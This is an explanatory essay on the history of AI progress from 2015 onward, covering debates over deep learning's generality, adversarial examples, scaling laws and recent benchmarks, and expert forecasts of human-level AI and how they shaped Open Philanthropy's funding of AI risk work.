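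The effect on the choice of problems was easier to see. The researchers told Open Philanthropy that less work was being done outside supervised learning than before, and that many people were trying to turn their problems into supervised ones. Olah cited Bengio's view that neglecting unlabelled data was an example of short-term thinking. But universities also encouraged researchers to choose supervised problems. Jacob Steinhardt said that a doctoral student who wanted a top academic job needed about 15 first-author papers, which made tasks with existing data attractive. Researchers understood so little outside supervised learning that a project there could easily fail. Companies were therefore probably not the only cause of the narrowing, although later studies cited in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) found that industrial research in particular had concentrated on a limited number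 of tasks and methods.

Bubeck thought it reasonable for companies to invest heavily in deep learning, but he wanted institutions with longer horizons to support other approaches too. He was therefore uneasy that all ten founding members of OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory, worked on deep learning. He thought researchers still lacked the mathematics to explain how a system could use what it had learned from one task to learn the next. The usual method was to start training on the new task with the weights from the old one, which he considered only a heuristic.

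## 2015: the dispute over whether progress was a change in kind

By the end of 2015 most researchers accepted that deep learning worked, but they disagreed about what its success meant. Some saw it as a better tool for a few tasks, mostly in perception, and expected the rest of AI to stay as hard as before. Others thought the field had found a general way to turn data and computing power into new abilities. If the second group was right, AI had changed in kind, because progress would no longer need a separate invention for each task.

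The case for a change in kind had four parts, which its supporters rarely set out together:

1. One learning procedure had improved tasks that had little in common.
2. Results kept improving as researchers added data and computing power.
3. Experts no longer needed to design the features a system used.
4. Progress would therefore spread to new tasks without many new ideas.

The final forecast depends on the other three claims, but it could be wrong even if they are all true. A method that works on a dozen tasks can fail on the next if that task requires something the others did not.

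### One procedure for many tasks

Google had the broadest experience with deep learning. Jeff Dean, one of its senior engineers, had helped start its work on large neural networks about three years earlier. Dean (2015) reported in *Building More Intelligent Computer Systems with Large-Scale Deep Learning* that dozens of groups at the company had since used the same software and algorithms for tasks including speech recognition, image recognition, translation and predicting which advertisements people would click on. Fortune's *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (2016) described the separate advances to general readers as "in essence, the same breakthrough".

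Mallah (2015) compiled a longer list, *The Top A.I. Breakthroughs of 2015*, for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Besides the Toronto team's Atari network and Berkeley's robot, it included networks with a separate memory that answered questions about stories, and a network that drew pictures from short English descriptions. Mallah warned that words such as "imagine" were only convenient shorthand and that the systems were still narrow.

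Some of his examples are weak evidence for a single procedure. One program matched the average American 11th-grade student on geometry questions from the SAT, a college entrance test, but it relied on a separate geometric reasoner to find the answers. Another generated a possible explanation of how flatworms regrow lost body parts, but it used genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary candidate solutions and keep the best.

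In 2016 the website Edge asked scientists and writers to name the most interesting recent scientific news. Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, chose AI and argued that most people had drawn the wrong conclusions from it. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he accepted that deep learning had performed stunningly and that speech recognition was much better than two or three years before. But he thought people were judging programs as they would judge a person. Someone who can translate a story about a terrorist attack can also say which characters will mourn for months, because they understand the language. A translation program probably has no such understanding, so its performance at one task is a poor guide to its competence at others.

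This objection weakens the conclusion people drew from the claim that one procedure had improved many tasks, but not the claim itself. Google's groups shared a training method, yet training a network for one task didn't teach it the others. In the Toronto experiments, what a network had learned from some Atari games helped mainly with similar ones.

The range of tasks was also narrower than the lists suggest. At a panel on deep learning in July 2015, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence said it had succeeded mostly at things people do effortlessly. Bengio also said it had not yet revolutionised language processing, despite huge progress over the previous year. Both remarks come from Cho's (2015) *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015*. Cho warned that his notes were paraphrases and probably imprecise.

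### Old algorithms on faster machines

Brooks attributed the success of deep learning largely to ideas from the mid-1980s and far more computing power. He meant this to deflate the excitement, but supporters named similar causes. Clark credited cheaper cloud computing, more plentiful data and free software. Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, credited specialised hardware and open-source software.

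The two sides largely agreed on what had caused the progress but drew opposite conclusions. If an old algorithm improves whenever it gets more computing power, its age is no reason to expect progress to stop. The objection matters only if computing power or data is about to run out.

Data was the more likely bottleneck. People had to label ImageNet's photographs, and most problems have no such collection. Mallah conceded that deep learning required a lot of training data, whereas people can often learn from a single example. Deep learning's leaders shared its critics' complaint about labelled data. At the July panel, Bengio called for more work on unsupervised learning, which does not need labels, and LeCun, Schmidhuber and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed.

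Reinforcement learning works without labels but takes a lot of practice. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, illustrated this with Frostbite, one of the 49 Atari games that DQN had learned. The player jumps between moving ice floes, adding a piece to an igloo with each new floe, and must reach the finished igloo before time runs out. DQN trained on 924 hours of play, compared with about two for the human tester, and still scored less than 10% of the tester's level. A later version with improved replay reached 83% of the tester's level, but it was at only 46% after 231 hours and barely better than random play after two.

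Two of the researchers then tried the game. They watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and both beat the tester's average score within 20 minutes of practice. The trial was informal, and both players had an argument to make, but the difference in practice time is so large that a more careful trial would be very unlikely to reverse the result.

People can also switch to a new goal immediately. Lake, Ullman and colleagues gave the examples of playing Frostbite for the lowest possible score, or beating a friend by only a little to spare their feelings. DQN would need retraining for each new goal, because its action values predict only the reward it was trained on.

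A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to a new game with years of relevant experience, whereas DQN starts with none. The researchers agreed and replied that this was their point. People already know that objects persist and are solid, and that other agents have goals. A machine that learns as people do would need this knowledge, along with the ability to build causal models and to recombine familiar parts.

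Their reply changes the objection, because the difficulty may be that each network began its task knowing almost nothing, rather than that gradient descent learns slowly. The paper allowed that future networks might acquire the missing knowledge from earlier training on related tasks, in which case the remedy could be more deep learning.

### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples posed a different problem for the claim that networks could learn their own features. These are inputs with a small, often invisible alteration that makes a trained network give a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a quick way to produce them, the fast gradient sign method.

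Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The attack keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. Every pixel value moves by the same small amount, ε, and the sign of the gradient determines whether it goes up or down:

x̃ = x + ε × sign(dL/dx)

Here x is the original image, x̃ is the altered image, and L is the loss for the correct label. Suppose a simple classifier computes a weighted sum of four pixels and outputs "dog" if the sum is positive. The pixels are 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and the weights are 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1.

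- Original score: 0.08 − 0.05 + 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.05, so the answer is "dog".
- Attack with ε = 0.007: the pixels with positive weights go down by 0.007 and the others go up by 0.007. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.007 = 0.0007.
- New score: 0.05 − 4 × 0.0007 = 0.0472, so the answer is still "dog".

Four pixels are too few for the attack to work. The 2012 ImageNet winner took in 150,528 numbers per image, and with weights of the same size the attack would lower the score by 150,528 × 0.0007, or about 105. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by √150,528 × 0.0007, or about 0.27. This is why a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail against an attack that a person cannot see.

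Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's answer for a photograph by shifting pixel values by ε = 0.007, about the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can record. On handwritten digits they used a larger ε of 0.25, which left the digits easy for people to read but raised one network's error rate from about 1% to 89.4%. The network's average confidence on the altered digits was 97.6%.

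"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compared networks that altered images could fool to a "Potemkin village", a façade that looks convincing until someone goes behind it. The networks had found features that worked on natural images, but not the features people use to recognize a 3 or a 7. Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the difference, because they contain no altered images.

Linear classifiers have the same flaw. One that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% wrong under the same attack. Goodfellow and colleagues thought deep networks had an advantage here, since they can at least represent a function that resists such changes. Generating adversarial examples throughout training and adding them to the training images cut the network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead barely helped. Even the improved network had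 an average confidence of 81.4% when it was fooled, so its confidence was little help in spotting these errors.

They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear classifier in the example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found that a network behaves less linearly in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This contradicts the explanation, although the attack still works. In 2015 researchers therefore had a reliable way to break their networks and a partial defence, but no established account of the cause.

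### Learning a character from one example

In December 2015, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, presented a system that could learn a new handwritten character from a single example. Their method, Bayesian program learning (BPL), used no neural network. It represents each character as a short program for drawing it. To invent a character and draw it, the system makes a series of random choices:

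1. It picks the number of pen strokes and the number of simple movements in each.
2. It builds each stroke from a library of movements, where the probability of a movement depends on the one before.
3. It places each stroke either independently or at the start, at the end or along the length of an earlier stroke.
4. To draw one copy, it adds small variations in the hand's movement, stretches or tilts the whole character, and turns the strokes into ink.

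If ψ is the program, θ one drawing of the character and I the resulting image, their joint probability is

P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(I | θ)

The system learned the probabilities for these choices from 30 alphabets. To recognise a new character, it searches for the programs most likely to have produced the example, adjusts them to fit each candidate image, and picks the candidate they explain best.

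The test used alphabets that were new to the system. Given one character, the system had to find the same character among 20 from that alphabet drawn by someone else. A random guess would be wrong 95% of the time.

| System | Error rate |
|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Neural network designed for this kind of comparison | 8.0% |
| BPL without what it had learned about how copies vary | 11.0% |
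| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% |
| BPL limited to one stroke per character | 14.0% |

When the models were trained on only five alphabets, BPL's error rate rose to about 4% and the convolutional network's to between 22% and 24%. BPL could also draw new copies, and judges who saw nine of them beside nine by people identified BPL's 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

This was strong evidence that a system with the right structure can learn from far less data. But the researchers had supplied that structure by building in the knowledge that characters consist of pen strokes, and BPL learned from recordings of the strokes as well as from images. To apply the method to dogs or furniture, someone would have to find a way to describe those things as programs. Deep learning had become popular partly because it avoided such work. BPL also did not represent symmetry, parallel lines,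 or the fact that the bar across a 7 is optional.

Mallah listed BPL among the year's breakthroughs, as a way around deep learning's need for data. Its success supports the view that AI was advancing, but counts against the narrower claim that one learning procedure would be enough.

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum presented the test as a challenge to neural networks. Many researchers took it up, but most used an easier version in which the 20 characters came from different alphabets. In a progress report, *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), the team retested one of the best new methods on the original task. The method was a network trained on many small problems of the same one-example form. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) lists that network's accuracy as 86.3%, no better than the convolutional network of 2015.

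*Local Contrast Learning*, a 2018 preprint, had already reported that its network reached 98.92% on the original test, above both BPL and people. Lake's team still considered the challenge unsolved, arguing that deep networks had not matched people on the original task without heavy use of artificially altered training images. Neural networks could probably reach human accuracy by then, but they needed more help with the data than a person does.

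### Mountains in fog

The forecast that progress would spread rested partly on a sense that it was accelerating. Dean told Clark in December 2015 that the pace of AI was "actually speeding up", and compared the change to the point in evolution when animals first had eyes. Mallah wrote that people in the field agreed, and that most new work built on results from earlier the same year. Mallah's prediction that a program would dominate Go in 2016 came true by March. Clark (2016), in *Why AI development is going to get even faster. (Yes, really!)*, expected progress to accelerate further as researchers in other fields took up neural networks and contributed their own ideas.

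Whether progress was speeding up depends on how it is measured. The winning ImageNet error fell by 10.5 percentage points in 2012, then by 4.1, 4.5 and 3.1 points in the next three years, so the largest drop came in 2012. As a share of the previous year's error, the reductions were 41%, 27%, 40% and 46%, and progress appears to accelerate after 2013. Neither series shows how fast deep learning would advance on tasks it could not yet do well.

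Brooks thought there was no scientific reason to expect a sudden and sustained run of breakthroughs. Each recent result had taken years of work, and researchers had made similar predictions in the 1950s, 1960s and 1980s. He doubted that deep learning alone could handle spatial or deductive reasoning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, shared some of these doubts. Krakovna reported that Marcus and Zoubin Ghahramani had announced a company, Geometric Intelligence, to develop an alternative to deep learning that would learn from less data. Marcus wanted AI researchers to study how human minds acquire knowledge, and watching his toddler had partly inspired the company.

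The two sides met on 10 December at *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), a NIPS symposium with a panel on when general AI might arrive. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means a system that can handle the wide variety of problems people can. Conn (2015) reported in *The AI Wars* that LeCun complained he didn't know what "human-level intelligence" really meant.

LeCun compared the route to general AI to a journey through mountains in fog, where each mountain is a problem that researchers must solve. Some mountains are visible, but the fog hides an unknown number of others, so nobody can estimate the time of arrival from the visible ones. The comparison fits badly with the idea that progress needed few new ideas, but it does not show that many problems remained, because the number hidden could be small.

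Andrew Ng, Baidu's chief scientist, went further. He had often compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and he now changed Mars to Alpha Centauri, another star system. According to Krakovna, Ng mainly argued that even superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, cannot predict anything five years ahead, so longer-term predictions are useless.

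Murray Shanahan, one of the symposium's organisers, replied that complete uncertainty beyond five years means that nobody can rule out general AI within 20. The reply is sound, and it exposes a tension in Ng's position. To say that general AI is as remote as a crowded Alpha Centauri is itself to make a long-range prediction. But Shanahan's point gives no reason to think that general AI would come within 20 years either. It only moves the question to what people should do when they don't know. (Surveys of experts, which tried to put numbers on the timing, are a separate matter.)

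Conn also reported that Ng and LeCun both thought another "AI winter" was likely, in which research would stall for years or decades. At the July panel, Hassabis and Schmidhuber had not expected one. Cho agreed with them, partly because companies already used neural networks in working products. The symposium's speakers agreed that AI would improve gradually rather than in one dramatic event. This agreement didn't settle the dispute, because a general method can also produce gradual progress.

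### Transformers, text and scale

Later work answered some of these objections and changed the form of others. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network built mainly from the attention mechanism that had improved machine translation in 2014. In the earlier system, each word of the translation drew on the words of the source sentence, whereas in a transformer each word can draw on the other words in the same text.

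As Bengio and colleagues explain, every word gets three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To compute a score, the network multiplies one word's query by another word's key, entry by entry, and adds the results. For example, a query of (1, 1) and the keys (2, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, −1) give scores of 2, 1 and −2. As in the translation system, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the first word's new representation is the weighted sum of the values.

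A recurrent network has to read a text one word at a time, while a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits GPUs much better.

Developers then trained transformers to predict missing or following words in ordinary text. The text supplies the answers, so nobody has to label it. This largely removed the objection about labelled data, at least for language. It was also a form of unsupervised learning, which LeCun and Bengio had correctly said in 2015 was missing.

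It also became possible to measure the effect of scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. With enough data and training time, a model with N weights had a loss of about

L(N) = (C / N)^0.076

where C is a constant. Ten times as many weights multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, so it falls by 16%. They found similar curves for data and computing power. This is the best evidence for the claim that results improve with resources, because the improvement was regular enough to predict. The same formula shows how expensive the improvement is, since halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights. It also predicts only the average error in guessing words, and says nothing about which abilities a model will have.

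Some of those abilities bear on the dispute of 2015. GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion weights, could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Lake, Ullman and colleagues had asked how a machine could bring rich prior knowledge to a new task, and training on text turned out to be one way. People do it differently, since GPT-3 trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Brooks had used questions about who would mourn in a story to distinguish human translators from programs, and language models can answer those questions too. A defender of his view could reply that answering them is still only performance and not evidence of general competence.

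In 2021 Bengio and colleagues expected larger models to keep improving but thought that scaling alone could not fix three weaknesses. Deep learning needed too many labelled examples or trials, performed poorly when conditions differed from those in training, and was still at an early stage on problems that require a deliberate sequence of steps. From 2024 developers went beyond scaling alone, using reinforcement learning to train language models to work through long chains of reasoning before answering.

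FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, put the best score at about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025 and at 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch had corrected and shortened the set in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but corrections could explain only part of the rise. This result makes Brooks's doubts about deductive reasoning hard to maintain, unless one stresses his words "by itself".

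ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the Frostbite challenge. Its small interactive environments come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best of the leading AI models scored 0.5% when the test was released in March. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that by September Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard supporting software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The difference shows that results still depend on the engineering around the network as well as on the network itself. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

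The 2015 forecast was partly right. Gradient descent and backpropagation spread to tasks that had seemed to need other methods, and scale accounts for much of the improvement. But the progress also required new ideas, including the transformer, training on text and the later use of reinforcement learning for reasoning. Each of these ideas had precursors by 2015, and the new ideas were far fewer than the tasks that language models can now do.

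LeCun still thinks the main obstacles lie ahead. In January, both he and Hassabis denied that language models were a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it (Fortune, 2026). In April, LeCun told an audience at Brown University that such systems "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they handle language well (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In September, after Astra's release, he still called language models "not a viable path" (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). That month, Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI (Expansión, *AGI has arrived*, 2026).

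LeCun does not deny that the models are useful, and in an interview for Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he agreed that there was a market for them. He objects that a system trained to predict sequences of words or other discrete symbols gains no understanding of the world. This deserves to be taken seriously for a technical reason. A model that predicts the next word chooses from a finite vocabulary and can give every option a probability. A video can continue in too many ways to list, and in 2021 Bengio and colleagues described representing all the plausible continuations as an essentially unsolved problem. High scores in mathematics and on small interactive puzzles do not show whether a language model could predict what happens in a real kitchen well enough to work there.

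## Forecasts of human-level AI made in 2015 and 2016, and their use in funding decisions

In 2015, foundations had to decide whether to spend money on the risks of advanced AI, even though some researchers thought nobody could see more than five years ahead in the field. Not spending made sense only if powerful AI was very far off or nobody could yet do anything useful about the risks. Surveys of AI researchers gave middle estimates for human-level AI between 2040 and about 2060, but the researchers disagreed enormously. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, concluded that such dates deserved little trust, but that a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was reason enough to act.

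### What the surveys measured

Forecasts usually concerned high-level machine intelligence. In their 2014 surveys, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it as a machine that can carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". They surveyed four groups, and the median date given for a 50% chance of reaching it was 2040. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) trusted only one of the four groups, the 100 most-cited living AI scientists. Participants in other surveys were mostly not AI scientists, were enthusiasts for general AI, or had attended a particular event.

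Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 scientists to assume that science would continue without major disruption and to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine. Twenty-nine replied:

| Chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

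The means are later than the medians because a few people gave very distant dates. If five experts answer 2035, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2200, the median is 2050 but the mean is 2077. The low response rate may also bias the results toward early dates, since people who expect AI soon may be more eager to answer. Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 randomly chosen non-respondents to reply, and the two who did gave earlier dates than the average, which is slight evidence against such a bias.

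"Most human professions" is also vague. Muehlhauser suggested a stricter definition, under which a machine must match the median paid worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. At the top of that range, an hour of work that a person does for $30 would cost $300,000, and nobody would lose a job to the machine. People worried about employment would therefore need a forecast of when machines can do the work at ordinary human cost, while people worried about losing control of AI would need one for a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, at any cost.

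Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, showed how much forecasts depend on the wording of the question. In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers with papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. They asked most respondents when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. They asked a smaller, randomly chosen group when machines could do every occupation, and those answers reached a 50% chance only after 122 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should not be later than the first. The 77-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

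The respondents had a better basis for describing their own experience than for making forecasts. Sixty-seven percent said machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their careers, and 10% said it had progressed faster in the first half. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had, and 12% wanted it to have less.

### Reasons to distrust the dates

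Muehlhauser suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because a shorter estimate seems too soon when nobody can see a path to it and a longer one seems overconfident. Katja Grace had collected the published forecasts, and by his rough reading of her chart, the median date had moved back by about a year every year, so it stayed about the same distance away whatever happened in the field.

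The later editions of Grace's survey did not follow that pattern. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047 in the 2023 edition, and by 2042 in the edition from September 2026. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023 and 16 in 2026, much faster than time passed. Researchers seem to have revised their views in response to what AI systems could do, although the 2023 edition also covered more conferences, so part of that change may come from who answered. The revisions show that the answers were not just a habit of placing AI a few decades ahead, though they don't make the new date reliable.

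The forecasts were also doubtful because optimists about general AI are more likely to enter the field, and early dates are more likely to appear in print. Forecasters almost never explained their reasoning in enough detail for anyone to see where they disagreed. In conversation, Muehlhauser sometimes changed people's minds about one part of their argument, such as how to allow for the field's small budgets in the past, but they rarely changed their final estimates. He thought those parts might never have determined their estimates, and suspected the same of his own.

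Muehlhauser (2015) had more hope for extrapolating measured trends, because an earlier review of technology forecasts had found that this usually worked better than expert judgement. The common method was to estimate how much computation the human brain does and then work out when that much would become affordable. One version implied that it already cost about $3 an hour, while another gave dates between 2042 and 2087. When he first published the study, he found it interesting that such estimates agreed so well with the experts. By April 2016 he put very little weight on them, because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. For example, computers had probably matched the computation of a honeybee's brain for some time, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy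 and built a home with others. The agreement with experts was also weak confirmation, since many of them had probably read the well-known hardware forecasts.

Muehlhauser's own 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years, or from 2025 to 2135. He called this interval unstable and thought that on another day he might say 15 to 90 years, or 10 to 150. He was confident only that no such machine would exist within 10 years, and October 2025 passed without one that met his definition. He based this prediction on a list of things AI could not yet do. For example, the most general system of 2015 could not beat the whole Atari library, so a modern game such as *Grand Theft Auto V* seemed a long way off.

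### Bolder forecasts from 2016

Shakirov extrapolated the performance of the networks themselves and concluded that superhuman AI was reasonably possible within 5 to 10 years. One of his trends was perplexity, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word. A perplexity of 24, about the best result on one large test in early 2016, means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between 24 equally likely words. For people, Shakirov used an old estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that English carries at least 0.648 bits of information per character. With 5.5 characters to a word, including the space, that gives

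2^(0.648 × 5.5) = 2^3.56 ≈ 11.8

Shakirov expected larger networks to get below 10. He thought chatbots might then write reasonable stories and answer with common sense, possibly before the end of 2016. He was right that predicting the next word could produce these abilities, which few people expected at the time, but it took several years longer.

His other main argument was much weaker. He assigned about 70% of the human cortex to functions such as vision, speech and learning from reward, claimed that neural networks already matched people at these, and saw no reason the other 30% should be much harder. But networks that matched people on ImageNet or Atari still couldn't do everything the visual cortex does, as their trouble with altered photographs had shown. His ten-year forecast period ends in 2026, and researchers still disagree about whether any system has reached human level.

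Shakirov also collected forecasts from well-known researchers. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a skewed distribution in which 2025 was the most likely year and 2028 the average. Geoffrey Hinton refused to predict anything more than five years ahead.

### How bad the old forecasts were

Many people dismissed all predictions of human-level AI because AI researchers had been wrong before. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser went back to the original sources and found that the early optimism was real but that later writers often exaggerated it.

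The best-known example is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The reporter also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a Stanford robot could explore the moon for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. Another popular example is Herbert Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Simon went on to explain which jobs people would keep because machines had less advantage in them, so it is unclear whether he meant anything like high-level machine intelligence.

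Other forecasts failed without any such excuse. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress around 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent" machine to about 1994. But in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42%, correctly, in more than 50.

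After about 1973, few experts suggested that human-level AI might arrive soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and the companies that bought them wanted useful tools. The record therefore contains only one clear period of overconfidence about human-level AI. That is some reason to discount enthusiasts' claims, but a poor reason to assume that every new forecast predicts too early a date. Muehlhauser admitted that he couldn't be sure the critics of the 1960s would have persuaded him at the time.

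### A 10% chance within 20 years

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI, drew on both studies in May 2016 to set out his own forecast. He considered transformative AI instead of human-level AI. Transformative AI means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could do this while lacking many human abilities, for example by greatly speeding up one important area of science. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would produce an estimate of at least 1%.

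The survey of the most-cited scientists was consistent with this estimate, since both the median and the mean date for a 10% chance fell before 2036. But Karnofsky gave the survey little weight because he thought the respondents had answered without much thought. They might also have projected past progress forward without allowing for the field's new money and people.

Karnofsky relied more on months of conversation with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, who were listing things that people could do and AI could not. The list wasn't obviously long, several of its problems might have the same solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. He thought that one to three more advances as general as deep learning might be enough. He acknowledged that his advisers were friends, early in their careers and not a representative sample, and that he couldn't publish most of the conversations.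 Outsiders therefore couldn't check the judgement of the few people his estimate depended on.

A funder can act on such an estimate without believing that transformative AI is likely. Suppose $10 million of safety research would prevent $1 billion of harm if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and would be worthless otherwise. The same money spent on a proven health programme would certainly do $30 million of good.

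| Chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Expected value of safety research | Value of health programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $30 million |
| 3% | $30 million | $30 million |
| 10% | $100 million | $30 million |

With these invented figures, the funder needs to know only whether the chance is above 3%. The $1 billion figure is harder to defend. If the research had only one chance in ten of preventing the harm, its expected value at 10% would fall to $10 million, and the health programme would be the better choice.

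Karnofsky had previously argued against letting a tiny probability of a vast benefit outweigh everything else. He thought 10% was different, because at that level he could still tell more likely events from less likely ones. For instance, he put the chance of meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less. He wrote that without the 10% estimate, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but a lower priority.

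Karnofsky's published view changed little over the next five years. In 2021, on his blog Cold Takes, he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

### Did long timelines misdirect the money?

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI claimed that Open Philanthropy and its allies at Oxford had overestimated how long AI would take, underestimated the risk of ruin, and let these beliefs control their funding. He invited people who knew the organisation to prove him wrong by showing that, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or greater fears had decided where substantial money went or had Open Philanthropy's reputation behind them. He would not count private disagreement among its staff as evidence.

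His main exhibit was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, with a median date of 2050. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when somebody could afford it. If training would take R operations with the methods of 2020, and better methods halve that number every h years, then in year t it takes

R × 2^(−(t − 2020)/h)

Cotra used values of h between 2 and 3.5 years. R was much harder to estimate, and she considered several biological comparisons. A comparison with what one brain computes in a lifetime gave a median of about 10²⁸ operations, and one with the whole of evolution gave about 10⁴¹. The second figure is ten trillion times the first, so the forecast date depends heavily on how much weight each comparison gets.

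Yudkowsky considered the whole approach invalid. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said he had changed Cotra's numbers to ones he thought correct and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky thought this showed that people chose numbers to fit a date they already had in mind. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his mind about the date. Both may be right, because working through a model can make a person's assumptions clear without showing that they are correct. Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

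The evidence counts against the part of the charge about Oxford. In 2017, the philosopher Toby Ord asked staff at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for when general AI would arrive. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle estimate was 17 years away, not 30 or more. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

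Views inside Open Philanthropy are harder to establish. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser denied that the organisation had a single institutional view. Yudkowsky had posted the same challenge on the forum LessWrong, as *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. A researcher who had worked at a Berkeley centre with Open Philanthropy funding replied there that a median of about 30 years and a 10% risk of ruin fairly described the organisation's views around 2020. But he doubted that these views had much effect on grants for technical research, because funders usually concentrate on the cases where AI comes soon and is dangerous. He also recalled that a staff member had refused to tell him what they believed, fearing that grant recipients would change their views to match.

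In his reply, the person who had overseen the AI work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, made a similar point. He conceded his timelines had probably been too long, and now put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%. But he had spent a lot of time considering what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. People with the shortest timelines had often wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy, and he thought following their advice would in many cases have made things worse.

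This defence works better for the decision to enter the field than for the choice of projects within it. An urgent project might be worth 100 units if AI arrives within ten years and nothing otherwise, while a slow one, such as training doctoral students, might be worth 50 units if AI arrives later and nothing if it comes sooner. At a 10% chance of early arrival, the urgent project has an expected value of 10 units and the slow one 45. At 50%, the values are 50 and 25. The urgent project becomes the better choice once the chance passes one-third, so a funder who says 10% when the right answer is 40% will choose the wrong project even after thinking carefully about early arrival. Nobody in the exchange went through the grants to see which kind of project Open Philanthropy had favoured.

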